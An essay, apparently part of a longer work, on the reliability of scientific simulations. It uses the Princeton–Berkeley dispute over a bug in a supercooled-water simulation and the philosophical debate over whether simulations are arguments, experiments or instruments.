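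In 2009 Pablo Debenedetti's group at Princeton University made this calculation for ST2 and found two liquids below a critical temperature of about 237 kelvins. David Chandler, a celebrated theorist at the University of California, Berkeley, and his graduate student David Limmer objected in *The Putative Liquid-Liquid Transition is a Liquid-Solid Transition in Atomistic Models* (2011) that density cannot distinguish a light liquid from ice, because the two have about the same density in this model. They added a second coordinate that measures how regularly the molecules are arranged. In their samples of 216 molecules, it is about 0.05 for a liquid and 0.5 for ice. At 235 kelvins and roughly 2,200 atmospheres they also found two valleys, but the light one was ice, so they concluded that ST2 had only one liquid.

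Limmer and Chandler suggested, reasonably, that the Princeton group had stopped its runs too early and mistaken half-frozen water for a liquid. Their sequel, *The Putative Liquid-Liquid Transition is a Liquid-Solid Transition in Atomistic Models* (2013), describes how this could happen. If a cold run starts from warmer configurations and stops too soon, a remnant of the warm liquid stays in the results and looks like a valley. The error bars are then deceptively small because successive samples resemble one another.

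### Seven years

Physics Today's *The war over supercooled water* (2018) reports that the groups first tried to settle the matter together and agreed to exchange fixed arrangements of molecules to check that both were using the same model. Comparing fixed arrangements tests the forces but cannot reveal a mistake in how the code moves the molecules. Relations worsened in 2012, when the Princeton group decided to publish new results before the two sides had agreed.

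Jeremy Palmer, whom Debenedetti had hired to speed up the Princeton programs, presented their work at a conference in Bristol in 2013. Chandler challenged him to say what was wrong with the Berkeley simulations, and Palmer replied that he suspected a bug. He was guessing, because he had never seen the code. He and Debenedetti asked for it late that year. According to Palmer, nobody refused, but the code did not arrive.

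In 2014 Palmer, Debenedetti and colleagues published a much more thorough calculation in *Nature*. At 228.6 kelvins and about 2,400 atmospheres they found two liquids, with densities of about 1.15 and 0.90 grams per cubic centimetre, separated by a ridge of about $4k_BT$. Ice formed a third, lower valley. They computed the path between liquid and ice twice, starting once from the liquid and once from ice, and got the same landscape. An unfinished freezing process would have given two different ones. They also repeated the liquid part of the calculation with five other methods.

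Another test varied the sample size. If the valleys are true phases, a sample on the ridge contains both liquids with a boundary between them. The energy of that boundary grows with its area, which is proportional to the number of molecules to the power 2/3. Going from 192 molecules to 600 should therefore roughly double the height of the ridge, and the group's results were consistent with this.

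Chandler (2014) argued in *Illusions of phase coexistence* that the published data did not justify the claim of a stable boundary between two liquids. The Princeton group responded by announcing that it would release its code, hoping that Berkeley would do the same.

A year later, Smallenburg and Sciortino (2015), in *Tuning the Liquid-Liquid Transition by Modulating the Hydrogen-Bond Angular Flexibility*, approached the question by letting the charges on each ST2 molecule swing slightly away from their fixed directions. This makes the bonds more flexible and ice less stable. With a swing of up to 11.5 degrees, both liquids were more stable than ordinary ice at the critical temperature, so the light one could not be ice starting to form. Because they changed the model gradually from rigid to flexible, they could also link the transition between these two liquids to the disputed one in ordinary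 ST2.

Chandler criticised the Princeton work again in *Nature* in early 2016 and wrote that the Berkeley scripts were "freely available upon request". The Princeton group immediately asked for them again. It received a working version after several e-mails and an appeal to the journal's editors, more than two years after its first request. Palmer needed about a week to pick out three or four places where a mistake was likely. Testing them took a few months, and by summer the team had found the error.

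### How the code went wrong

Both groups used Monte Carlo methods, in which a program proposes random changes to the sample and accepts or rejects each by a rule. The Berkeley group used a variant called hybrid Monte Carlo. The program gives the molecules random velocities, lets them move for a short time according to Newton's laws, and proposes the resulting arrangement as the next state. It accepts the proposal with probability

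$$\min\left[1,\; e^{-(\Delta K + \Delta U)/k_BT}\right]$$

where $\Delta K$ is the change in the energy of motion during the short run and $\Delta U$ the change in the energy stored in the forces between molecules.

This rule gives correct results only if the starting velocities have the spread that molecules really have at temperature $T$. Suppose $T$ is 235 kelvins but the programmer sets the velocities as if it were 265. Newton's laws conserve energy, so any energy of motion the molecules lose becomes stored energy. The exponent therefore stays near zero, and the program accepts nearly every proposal. After many rounds the molecules are arranged as in water at 265 kelvins, although the formula still contains 235.

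The Berkeley code had a more complicated version of this fault. To produce starting velocities, it picked pairs of molecules at random and swapped the velocities of their atoms. But the three atoms of a rigid molecule must move so that the molecule travels and turns as one piece, and velocities taken from a molecule that points another way generally don't meet this condition. In a test at 300 kelvins, the molecules' movement through space corresponded to a temperature of about 597 kelvins and their rotation to about 3.

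At equilibrium the two temperatures should be equal. Their average is 300 kelvins, and a rigid molecule has three ways of turning and three of travelling, so the total kinetic energy was almost exactly right and a check of it would have missed the error. But the two faults did not cancel in their effect on the molecules' arrangement, which was as if the water were tens of degrees too hot. The Berkeley group had set the temperature only a few degrees below the critical point, so the simulated water was in effect well above it, where there is only one liquid.

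The error also produced false support for the Berkeley explanation of the disagreement. Limmer and Chandler had argued that density settles much faster than molecular order, so half-frozen water could be mistaken for a liquid. The error made molecules travel too fast and barely turn, which would make density appear to settle much faster than order. In correct simulations of the dense liquid, Palmer and colleagues found that density settled more slowly than order.

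Palmer, Haji-Akbari and colleagues published the diagnosis in April 2018 in *Comment on "The putative liquid-liquid transition is a liquid-solid transition"*. Their strongest evidence is a controlled comparison. The Berkeley code reproduced the published landscape with one liquid when they ran it unchanged, but gave a landscape with two liquids when they corrected only the starting velocities.

Chandler had died in April 2017, two months after the group submitted its paper. Limmer wrote a reply at the journal's invitation, but it did not pass peer review. He told Physics Today that nobody has to set the velocities "in a specific way" to sample correctly. This is true in general, but a different choice of velocities requires a different acceptance rule, and the Berkeley code kept the standard one. He also said he had been willing to share the code but had no help preparing it for outsiders,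 whereas Debenedetti could assign people to the job.

Most accounts of the flaw come from the Princeton side, which had a stake in the outcome. But other groups had found two liquids in ST2 with their own programs, and no independent calculation has reproduced the Berkeley result.

### What the dispute settled about water

When Physics Today asked Debenedetti whether the resolution had brought anyone closer to knowing if real water has two liquid phases, he answered, "No." The result concerns the ST2 model. Limmer and Chandler had obtained most of their 2011 results with another model, mW, and researchers broadly agree with them that mW has only one liquid phase.

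Later simulators therefore turned to more realistic models. Thomas Gartner and colleagues at Princeton trained a neural network on quantum-mechanical calculations of the forces between water molecules. In 2022 APS Physics described their work as the strongest computational support for the transition up to then. Sciortino, Zhai and colleagues used a similar but more accurate description in *Constraints on the location of the liquid–liquid critical point in water* (2025) and placed the critical point near 198 kelvins and 1,250 atmospheres. Estimates from 2016 and 2018 had ranged from 168 kelvins at about 1,900 atmospheres to 190 kelvins at about 1,500.

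Experimenters have also reached no man's land. One team sprayed droplets at most a few hundredths of a millimetre across into a vacuum, where evaporation cooled them, and examined each with an X-ray pulse. Out of thousands of droplets, more than 100 were still liquid at 227 kelvins. A later experiment of this kind found that the compressibility peaks at a certain temperature, as the two-liquid proposal predicts, although others disputed the analysis. In 2020 Kim and colleagues reported in *Science* that they had heated dense glassy ice to about 205 kelvins with a laser. As the sample expanded, regions of low-density liquid appeared within microseconds, before ice formed. This is more direct evidence than any simulation can give, but the liquid existed so briefly that its properties are hard to measure.

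### What would have exposed the error sooner

Two simple tests would have been enough to expose the error. One is to calculate separate temperatures for the molecules' translation and rotation, which takes almost no computing. The other is to compare the average energy with that from an ordinary simulation, under conditions where nobody disputes the answer. When Palmer and colleagues made this comparison at atmospheric pressure, the Berkeley energies were clearly wrong.

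A further test works even when no other program is available. At a fixed volume, the probabilities of a stored energy $U$ in runs at two temperatures $T_1$ and $T_2$ should obey

$$\frac{P_1(U)}{P_2(U)} \propto \exp\left[-U\left(\frac{1}{k_BT_1}-\frac{1}{k_BT_2}\right)\right]$$

so the logarithm of the ratio plotted against $U$ is a straight line of known slope. For runs at 300 and 310 kelvins that are really at 330 and 340, the slope comes out about 17 per cent too shallow. Nobody needs to know the right energy of water to notice this.

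The Princeton group made its programs three or four times faster in response to criticism that its runs were too short. A longer Berkeley run, however, would only have reproduced the wrong result more precisely. The small error bars in the 2011 paper measured the scatter between samples, so they could not show that all the samples were too hot.

A fuller written description might have exposed the error. The 2011 paper cites the standard method and gives the proportion of each type of move and the share that the program accepted, but it does not state how the program chose the velocities. *Molecular packing and chemical association in liquid water*, a 2010 paper on the same kind of simulation, states in one sentence that the velocities come from the bell-shaped distribution for the chosen temperature. If Limmer and Chandler had written that they swapped atomic velocities between random pairs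 of molecules, a specialist would probably have asked whether this is allowed for rigid molecules.

But authors leave out what seems routine to them. Limmer and Chandler wrote that their procedures for ST2 were "identical" to those for mW, apart from the formula for the forces. A molecule in mW is a single particle that cannot rotate, so swapping velocities there cannot shift energy from rotational to translational motion. ST2 molecules can rotate, so the same step was harmful there, though a reader could easily find the word "identical" reassuring. Readers can therefore find such an error in a written description only if the author mentions the step and they know why it matters.

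The written method was still useful for comparison. One of the six methods in the 2014 paper was hybrid Monte Carlo, which the Princeton group had programmed for itself in the standard form, and it gave two liquids. The Berkeley code gave a different answer, which strongly suggested that it did something the published description did not mention, but finding out what required the code itself.

### How common are such faults?

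Few people have counted the faults in scientific software. Post and Votta cite studies that found about seven per thousand lines of Fortran, a language long used for scientific programs, and note that other complex software has a similar rate. At that rate, a program of 100,000 lines contains about 700 faults. Most may never affect a result, but nobody knows in advance which ones will.

Les Hatton and Andy Roberts measured the effect on results in 1994, in *How accurate is scientific software?* They ran the same seismic data, the underground echoes that oil companies use to look for oil, through nine commercial packages with the same settings. Different companies had written the packages in Fortran, from the same or similar published mathematics. The results drifted apart by about 1 per cent for every 4,000 lines of code that the data passed through, or 10 per cent after 40,000 lines. The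 differences were not random, so averaging the packages would not have removed them. Programming tools have improved since, but the companies that wrote the packages already had better quality control than most software developers of the time.

In 2022 Ana Trisovic and colleagues re-ran more than 9,000 files of research code in the language R from a public archive, and 74 per cent stopped with an error. After automatic cleaning, 56 per cent still did. These failures were visible, whereas the Berkeley code ran smoothly and produced a plausible landscape despite its error.

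Established methods can also contain faults that researchers overlook. Many programs keep the temperature steady by periodically rescaling all the velocities. Some versions of this gradually drain energy from the molecules' internal motions into the drift of the whole sample, until it becomes a frozen lump flying through space. *Anomalous Effects of Velocity Rescaling Algorithms* reports that use of two such procedures kept growing after researchers had described the fault. *MD Simulation of Water Using a Rigid Body Description* (2023) found an imbalance like the one in the Berkeley code in ordinary simulations of rigid water. Researchers commonly advance such simulations in steps of two femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second), but the molecules' rotation was colder than their movement through space at every step length tested except half a femtosecond. Comparing programs would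 not reveal this if they all used the usual two-femtosecond step.

### Opacity and reliability

The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave the usual definition of epistemic opacity. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the elements that matter for justifying its result. It is essentially opaque if nobody with human abilities could know them all. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, distinguish two reasons a person may lack this knowledge. The person may have no access to the steps, or may have access but be unable to check them all in the time available. Someone who knows how a processor works could justify every step of a program that prints two words, but nobody could do so for a run of trillions of operations.

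The water dispute involved both kinds of opacity. Nobody could have followed the arithmetic of a Berkeley run, but nobody needed to, because the mistake was in the instructions, which Palmer could read. For more than two years, the Princeton group had no access to them. This supports Julian Newman, whom Durán and Formanek quote as arguing that well-designed software is not opaque. Durán and Formanek reply that good design also hides details on purpose, so that a programmer can use a routine without knowing how it works. They are right too, but here a readable program would have been enough to find the mistake.

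Durán and Formanek argue that researchers can be justified in believing a simulation's results even if nobody can check every step. Their account, computational reliabilism, is adapted from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who compared a reliable way of forming beliefs to a good espresso machine, which makes the next cup more likely to be good. On their account, a researcher may believe a result if the simulation that produced it is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They name four sources of evidence for reliability: verification and validation, agreement between different models, the past record of the methods, and the knowledge of experts. They also require reasons for trusting each source.

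In 2011 all four seemed to give the Berkeley result some support. The two groups had begun exchanging configurations to check that their models matched, and the simulated liquid in mW followed the trends of real cold water. Limmer and Chandler had also found a single liquid in a model of silicon, and in 2013 they added further models. Hybrid Monte Carlo was an established method. Chandler was among the most respected experts in the field, and Angell recalled that people asked, "Who are you going to believe, Chandler or Debenedetti?"

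Each kind of support was weaker than it looked. The exchange could not test velocities, and the match with real water was for a different model. The agreement between models came from a single group, and for two of the three versions of ST2, Limmer and Chandler had adjusted their first result instead of running new simulations. The standard method had a good record, but the code did not follow it. Durán and Formanek themselves rank expert knowledge as a weak source.

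In hindsight, Durán and Formanek's account gives the right answer, since the code was unreliable for ST2 and nobody was justified in trusting it. It is less help to readers at the time, who also have to decide which process to judge. Berkeley's hybrid Monte Carlo was reliable for single particles but unreliable for rigid molecules, and only someone who already understood the error would have thought to separate the two. Durán and Formanek concede that they cannot measure how much each source contributes or say where the chain of reasons ends.

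Still, the four sources worked once people used them independently. By 2015 the Princeton group had six methods that agreed, and outsiders had confirmed the existence of two liquids with their own programs and a modified model. Readers therefore had good reason to reject the Berkeley result a year before anyone outside Berkeley saw its code.

### Tests, open code and rewriting

Post and Votta list five common ways to verify a program and warn that each has limits. Some of these methods would have been more likely than others to catch the Berkeley error.

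| Verification technique | Effect on the Berkeley error |
|---|---|
| Solve a problem with an exact answer | exposes it if the problem has rigid molecules, for example on springs, but not with single particles |
| Check that errors shrink as expected with finer steps | misses it, because the starting velocities are wrong at any step length |
| Solve a problem invented for the test | exposes it only if molecules can turn |
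| Monitor quantities that theory predicts | exposes it if travel and rotation are checked separately |
| Compare with other programs | exposes it if the comparison includes average energies |

A test's value thus depends on whether it covers the feature that changed. When the Berkeley group moved its method from single particles to rigid molecules, the method needed to be tested again.

Post and Votta also thought that peer review was a poor filter for computational work. Referees can seldom reproduce a result, so they judge whether it is plausible, partly by whether the author is a reputable scientist. In this dispute, judging by reputation favoured the side that was wrong. Post and Votta proposed that teams plan verification and validation like a project, with a budget, a schedule and a written record, and that funders pay for experiments designed to test codes. They most valued predictions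 made before the experiment.

Such work takes a lot of time and labor. Post and Votta drew on six weapons codes at US government laboratories and estimated that a team of 15 to 30 people needs about eight years to build one. They did not want exploratory codes to meet the standards for software whose failure could crash an aircraft. Limmer was a single student, but comparing two temperatures would have taken him an afternoon at most.

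Palmer and colleagues argue that scientists should have to make their code and data public, especially when a dispute depends on the code. But someone also has to read the code, because running it again is not enough. The Berkeley code gave the same wrong landscape when the Princeton group ran it. Still, if Limmer and Chandler had published their code in 2011, the week of reading and the months of testing could have come five years earlier.

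Writing a new program from the published description tests whether the description is complete and whether the result depends on one group's code. This works best when the second group does not reuse the first group's routines. Reading the original code then shows where the two programs differ. In *Hybrid Monte Carlo with LAMMPS*, Guo, Haji-Akbari and Palmer (2018) offer other researchers a more direct safeguard. They describe how to run hybrid Monte Carlo with LAMMPS, the widely used simulation package that the Berkeley group had also relied on, and document the consistency checks that their implementation passed.

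## What kind of argument a simulation makes

Kadanoff called an incomplete simulation "some sort of argument" but did not settle which sort. The philosopher Claus Beisbart defends the most literal answer in *How can computer simulations produce new knowledge?* (2012). His subject is the run itself, whereas Roundtree had studied how people write persuasively about a simulation. Beisbart argues that a run has premises and a conclusion, and that people learn from it as they learn from any other argument. This would explain how someone can learn about a star from a computer that has no contact with it.

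Beisbart adapted the idea from the philosopher John Norton, who had proposed it for thought experiments. Galileo, for example, imagined tying a light stone to a heavy one. If heavier things fall faster, the light stone should hold the heavy one back, but the two together are heavier than either and should fall faster still. Norton claimed that one can rewrite any thought experiment as an argument that justifies its conclusion equally well, and that anyone who goes through the thought experiment carries out that argument. Beisbart makes both claims about simulations, although he doubts that people reason step by step in a thought experiment, where they often just see what would happen.

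### A run written out as premises

Beisbart's example is a piece of gum that hangs from the ceiling on a thread and swings while someone pushes it at regular intervals. The program keeps two numbers, the angle $\varphi$ of the thread and the rate $v$ at which the angle changes, and updates both at every time step:

$$\varphi^{\text{new}} = \varphi + \Delta t\,v, \qquad v^{\text{new}} = v + \Delta t\,f(\varphi, v, t)$$

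where $f$ is the acceleration that gravity, friction and the pushes cause. Written as an argument, the run has premises that give the starting angle and rate, premises that state how each later value follows from the one before, and a conclusion that lists all the later values. The conclusion follows by logic alone, and a patient person could derive it on paper.

Computers round numbers, so the printed angles differ slightly from those the premises imply. Beisbart therefore weakens the conclusion to the claim that the gum is at *approximately* these angles. The simulation also computes the gum's motion in small jumps, although real gum moves smoothly. If the scientist then makes a claim about the smooth motion, Beisbart counts that as a further inference outside the run.

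The supernova run of 2004 fits the same scheme. The table reconstructs its argument from the paper by Plewa and colleagues.

| No. | Premise | Standing in 2004 | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The star has 1.36 solar masses, half carbon and half oxygen, at a uniform 30 million kelvins | assumed | a real star has simmered and churned for a century |
| 2 | Burning starts as one ball 50 km in radius, centred 12.5 km from the star's centre | assumed, with a reason | from some other starting states, the collision sets off no detonation |
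| 3 | The matter obeys the equations for a flowing gas under its own gravity | tested | the program mixed two fluids too slowly, perhaps because of the starting ripples |
| 4 | The flame moves as the subgrid rule prescribes | partly calibrated | with a rival rule, a similar star released about nine times as much energy |
| 5 | The star is symmetric around the axis through the bubble | assumed | two groups disagreed about what happens in three dimensions |
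| 6 | Cells of 8 km and time steps of at most 0.4 milliseconds are fine enough | assumed | results changed from grid to grid |
| 7 | The high-pressure spot that forms on the axis is the start of a detonation | judged from temperature and density | coarse cells can produce a false detonation |
| 8 | The detonation crosses the whole star and makes elements according to the density it meets | assumed | later runs made less of the lighter elements |

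The conclusion is that the star explodes as a Type Ia supernova and makes at most 0.71 solar masses of iron-group elements and at least 0.35 solar masses of lighter elements.

Plewa and colleagues started the burning slightly off-centre because the centre of the star churns, which they said makes an off-centre start more likely than one exactly in the middle. They also checked their gravity calculation, which approximated the star's pull by a series of terms describing ever finer departures from a round shape. They found that they needed at least three terms and used ten. Their paper contains no similar check of the cell size.

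Only the first six premises describe what the program computed, and the team added the other two in words. Meakin, Seitenzahl and colleagues (2008), in *Study of the Detonation Phase in the Gravitationally Confined Detonation Model*, later followed the mechanism through the detonation. Their simulated stars made only about 0.1 solar masses of the lighter elements, compared with Plewa and colleagues' 0.35. The comparison is loose because the yield depends on how far the star has expanded when the detonation arrives. Still, Plewa and colleagues had called 0.35 a lower limit because the star would keep expanding, though they warned that compression by the detonation could change the yields.

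### From "it happens" to "it could happen if"

The abstract of the 2004 paper describes "a detonation that will incinerate the white dwarf" without stating any conditions. Beisbart proposes a more cautious standard form, in which scientists state that the conclusion is true if the premises are. They may leave out premises that nobody disputes, as people do in ordinary conversation. For example, an astronomer can say that a planet will capture an asteroid without adding "if Newton was right about gravity".

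In the supernova case, the equations of flow and perhaps the make-up of the star were safe to leave out, but the other conditions were not. With those conditions stated, the 2004 result would have been that a white dwarf explodes in this way if it ignites in one small ball near its centre, its flame is as slow as the rule makes it, the streams meet at a point, and their collision starts a detonation that crosses the star. Later work suggests that, more generally, the mechanism could work if the bubble burns little fuel on its way out and the streams converge closely enough.

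The number of doubtful premises matters as well as how doubtful each one is. For any logically valid argument,

$$P(\text{conclusion false}) \le \sum_i P(\text{premise } i \text{ false})$$

Eight premises that are each 99 per cent probable make the conclusion at least 92 per cent probable. If each is 90 per cent probable, the lower limit falls to 20 per cent, even if the computer makes no mistake. The conclusion may be more probable than that, because it could be true for other reasons.

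### Can an argument that nobody follows justify belief?

Beisbart concedes that nobody can survey the argument behind a large run. He compares it to the proof of the four-colour theorem (four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ). The 1976 proof relied on a computer to check well over a thousand cases, and the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that it differed from earlier proofs because no person could review it. In 2005 mathematicians completed a version in which a proof-checking program verified every step. So an argument can justify belief even if nobody has followed all of it. But mathematicians can read the few assumptions behind a proof and agree on them, whereas the assumptions behind the supernova run include a flame rule and a grid, and checking every operation in that run would not have made the flame rule more certain.

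If no person follows the argument, it is unclear who carries it out. Beisbart answers with the extended mind hypothesis of the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. They imagine a man called Otto, who cannot remember a museum's address but keeps it in a notebook he always carries. They argue that Otto believes the museum is at that address even before he looks it up, because he uses the notebook as others use memory. Beisbart treats the scientist and the computer as one such system. He counts each stored number as a belief of the system, because the scientist could read it and would accept it, and each update as a step of reasoning, because the scientist accepts the rule behind it.

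Modellers often do not believe their stored numbers, however. No astrophysicist thinks that a white dwarf contains a flame several 8-kilometre cells thick. Beisbart replies that the argument may be about a model star, in which case the scientist needs another argument to extend the result to real ones. Alternatively, the premise may claim only that a real star behaves *as if* its flame followed the rule, which could be true. The Chicago group and its critics disagreed about an "as if" premise of this kind, and neither side could settle the question by running its own program.

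The Berkeley water program is a harder case. It swapped velocities between molecules in a way its programmers would not have accepted if they had understood the effect, so the scientist and the machine carried out a different argument from the one in the published paper. Beisbart admits that scientists' false beliefs about their programs cause problems for his account, and leaves them for future work. He also allows that a run may count as reasoning only if we stretch the word a little. These concessions weaken his account only to a limited extent, because a list of premises still helps critics find what a result depends on, whether or not anyone reasons through it.

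*Why computer simulations are not inferences* (2018) accepts that simulations follow the logic of valid arguments but denies that they work as arguments in practice or give knowledge in the same way. Someone who follows an argument sees why its conclusion holds, but someone who reads a program's output knows only that the program produced it, and must add the claim that the code does what its authors think it does. The output is then a premise for another argument, which people make in words. This view describes most readers of a published paper better than Beisbart's account does, while his is more useful to someone who has the code and wants to know which step to doubt.

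Beisbart deliberately leaves validation out of his reconstruction, though he thinks it also consists of arguments that could be added. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013, revised 2026), he took a different view in a 2017 paper, arguing that people may trust simulations as they trust their senses or the word of others, on the assumption that they work. John Symons and Ramón Alvarado object that we do not trust someone's arithmetic just because mathematics is reliable. The person must have shown some skill, and so must a program. Their objection is strong for partly calibrated simulations, which often combine parts that nobody has tested together.

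### Nothing new, or something in between

Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss argued in 2009 that simulations raise few new philosophical questions. They call the problems specific to simulation "mostly of a mathematical or psychological, not philosophical nature" (quoted in Durán 2018, *Computer simulations in science and engineering*). On their account, the questions are whether the model represents the system well and whether its equations have been solved accurately, and scientists asked both long before computers. This is sensible advice for partly calibrated simulations, since a doubtful flame rule would be just as doubtful on paper.

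Paul Humphreys replied that computers raise a new problem, because for the first time people are no longer the final judges of scientific results. Eric Winsberg's reply, which bears more directly on calibration, argues that one cannot always separate the model from its solution, because modellers sometimes choose equations that cancel the errors of their method. The EAGLE galaxy simulations, for example, use a rule that gives supernovae extra energy in dense gas, because numerical errors make the simulated gas there lose heat too quickly. Nobody can judge whether that rule is right without considering the program that uses it.

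Winsberg places simulation between theory and experiment. As Durán describes his account, modellers start from a theory and work down through more and more specific models to a model of the phenomenon. They add approximations and programming tricks that the theory does not justify, and they often have few observations to compare with the result. Winsberg thinks that these techniques earn trust through long use, as laboratory techniques do. A partly calibrated simulation would then deserve as much trust as its techniques have earned on similar problems. But it is hard to decide which problems are similar. The Berkeley group, for example, took a step that was harmless for single particles and applied it to molecules that can rotate.

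### Simulation as experiment

Scientists often call their simulation runs experiments. They set up conditions, wait to see what happens and are sometimes surprised, as the Chicago team was by the collision. Wendy Parker argues that a simulation study really is an experiment on the programmed computer. *Are computer simulations experiments?* (Beisbart, 2017) replies that experimenters must observe the thing they act on. Someone may run a program on a network that assigns it to any free machine, and never find out which one ran it. They learn about a simulated star from the output, but nothing about the hardware. Beisbart proposes instead that a simulation can model a possible experiment. *Computer simulations as experiments* (2008) also denies that simulations are informative because they run on physical machines.

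Parker's description suits some studies well. When Röpke and colleagues simulated the same star on five grids, they were in effect experimenting on a program, and they found that its results varied erratically from grid to grid. Heng, an astrophysicist, recommends this attitude in his essay *The Nature of Scientific Proof in the Age of Simulations* (2014), where he writes that anyone who uses a simulation as a laboratory has to "understand how to break it". Such an experiment supports claims about the program, but claims about a star also need the premises in the table.

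Parker also applies a standard from the philosopher Deborah Mayo to simulations. A simulation supports a hypothesis if it would probably have given a different result were the hypothesis false. The 2004 run does badly by this standard. Its grid forced the streams to meet on an axis, so it would have produced a focused collision whether or not streams on a real star converge. The comparison between solar models and sound waves does much better, because a centre 4 per cent cooler would have shown up clearly.

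Margaret Morrison argues that much accepted experimental work in particle physics and astrophysics already resembles simulation, because physicists vary parameters and compare values after an instrument has recorded its data. She suggests that if we deny that simulation can teach us about the world, we must also deny that this work can. The parallel only partly holds, because the physicists' instrument recorded data from the world, while only the calibrated parts of a partly calibrated simulation have a similar connection to it. Observations of galaxies constrained some of EAGLE's settings, but nobody had measured a flame in a white dwarf.

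### Simulation as instrument

In *Computer Simulations as Scientific Instruments*, Alvarado (2020) thinks of a simulation as a device, like a telescope, that people use to do mathematics or experiments, and he rejects comparing it with either. It therefore needs evidence of its own reliability, and neither a good theory nor skilled programmers can replace that evidence. He considers scientists who trust a program they cannot inspect, without such evidence, too much like people who consult an oracle. He accepts a simulation as a scientific instrument only if it has a strong theoretical basis, uses carefully prepared data and has empirical evidence behind its results.

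The standard solar model would pass this test, and the supernova simulation of 2004 would not. A partly calibrated simulation would be an instrument still under development, which its makers may use to look for new effects but should not yet use to measure them. Unlike a telescope, however, a simulation receives nothing from a star unless the modellers put it there. An astronomer can point a telescope at an unfamiliar object and still receive its light, but a modeller simulating such an object can rely only on the old rules.

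### Showing how something could happen

Many simulations try to show how something could happen rather than prove what does happen. In 1957 the philosopher William Dray described explanations of this kind, which philosophers call how-possibly explanations. In his example, radio listeners hear that a baseball player has caught a ball high up by a fence they know is twenty feet tall. They cannot understand how until they learn that a ladder led up to a platform there. The ladder removes their reason for thinking the catch impossible, but it does not explain why the catch had to happen.

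In Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation, the agents are squares of two colours on a chessboard, and each prefers neighbours of its own colour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schelling found that even mild preferences led to a fully segregated board. So a city can become segregated even if most of its residents don't insist on neighbours like themselves. The model does not show why any particular city is segregated, since laws and house prices may have mattered more there.

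The 2004 supernova simulation offered an explanation of this kind. Modellers had been starting the detonation by hand, and the simulated collision was a way it might start by itself.

A how-possibly explanation needs weaker premises than a claim about what happens, but not every premise can be weaker. The starting state only has to be one in which a white dwarf could ignite. The flame rule still has to be close to correct, because a flame that no star could have does not show what stars can do. The calculation also has to be accurate. If the detonation happened only because the grid cells were 8 kilometres wide, the run does not show how a real star could explode. Calling a run exploratory therefore excuses an unusual starting state but not a numerical error.

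### Many runs and simple models

Steven Bankes, a researcher at RAND, used the word "exploratory" differently in a 1993 paper on policy analysis. He argued that a single model can stand in for a system only when people know the system well. Otherwise, he proposed running many versions with different plausible assumptions and reasoning from the whole set. A single striking run can be exploratory in Kadanoff's sense, but in Bankes's sense it is only one sample. The supernova study by Röpke and colleagues came closer to his idea, since its clearest finding was a trend across many runs.

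However, the number of runs grows quickly with the number of uncertain settings. Ten settings with three plausible values each give 59,049 combinations, far too many for three-dimensional simulations of a star. Bankes's method therefore works best with models that take little computing time, which are usually simple ones. The runs also cover only the assumptions that somebody thought to vary. If every version assumes symmetry about an axis, the runs cannot show how that assumption affects the result.

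Simplicity can also be an advantage in its own right, as Batterman argued and Kadanoff agreed. Batterman was interested in why very different materials behave alike. Near its critical point, where liquid and vapour become indistinguishable, the difference between their densities shrinks as

$$\rho_{\text{liquid}} - \rho_{\text{vapour}} \propto (T_c - T)^{0.33}$$

where $T_c$ is the critical temperature. The exponent is about the same for xenon and carbon dioxide, and some magnets lose their magnetism by the same law. A model with every detail of a xenon atom might predict xenon's behaviour perfectly without explaining why carbon dioxide does the same. A much cruder model, a grid of arrows that point up or down and tend to line up with their neighbours, has the same exponent. Kadanoff's own work on blocks helps to explain why: as one describes a material in larger and larger blocks, most of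 the differences between materials drop out.

The model of the stalled shock in a collapsing star has a similar advantage. Blondin and colleagues left out neutrinos and nuclear reactions, so they could show that the shock can slosh without either. A full simulation might have produced the same sloshing without showing this.

A simple model explains something only if the details it leaves out do not matter, and that premise needs support. Near a critical point, theory and many experiments support it. In the off-centre supernova simulations, the outcome changed with the flame rule, the number of dimensions and the cell size, so a modeller could not safely have left those details out.

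Heng notes that scientists disagree about whether the simplest or the most complex model comes closer to the truth. He recommends building a series of models of varying complexity, as is standard in climate science, so that modellers can isolate the effect of each physical process. He also warns that complexity brings more adjustable parameters, and quotes a remark attributed to John von Neumann that with four parameters he could fit an elephant. Heng argues that a simulation that can fit any observation is hardly science.

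### How far observations can confirm a model

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, argued that nobody can verify or validate a model of a natural system. They were concerned with models that support public decisions, such as where to bury nuclear waste. Their main reason was that natural systems are open, meaning that modellers know the inputs incompletely and that unexpected influences can intervene. For example, someone might promise to stay at home and revise a paper if it rains, but be out when it rains because her mother has died. Her statement was incomplete, but someone who checked only whether she was at home would wrongly conclude that it was false.

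A match between model and data does not prove the model, since a different model might match equally well or two errors might cancel. Similarly, if someone works at home whenever it rains, finding her there does not show that it is raining, because she may have stayed in for another reason. Oreskes and colleagues report that modellers in hydrology, the study of water in the ground and on the surface, commonly tune a model to one part of the data and "verify" it on the rest. The second comparison usually fails, so they adjust the model again, which makes the rest of the data part of the calibration too. Oreskes and colleagues call the resulting fit "forced empirical adequacy". They also cite a review of five models whose forecasts researchers had later compared with events. None of the models had predicted accurately.

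Oreskes and colleagues conclude that observations can confirm a model only partly, and that confirmation grows with the number and variety of successful comparisons. The supernova mechanism had one such successful comparison. In some Type Ia supernovae, astronomers had seen calcium moving at about 20,000 kilometres per second, much faster than the other material they could identify. *Spectral Signatures of Gravitationally Confined Thermonuclear Supernova Explosions* reports that the structure of the debris in the off-centre model naturally explains this calcium.

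How much such a match supports a model $M$ depends on how easily other models could also produce the evidence $E$. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(M \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid M)\,P(M)}{P(E \mid M)\,P(M) + P(E \mid \text{not } M)\,P(\text{not } M)}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the mechanism initially has a 10 per cent probability and would certainly produce fast calcium. Observing fast calcium raises the mechanism's probability to only 18 per cent if fast calcium would be 50 per cent probable without it, but to 69 per cent if fast calcium would be 5 per cent probable without it. A modeller who compares observations with only one model cannot tell which case applies.

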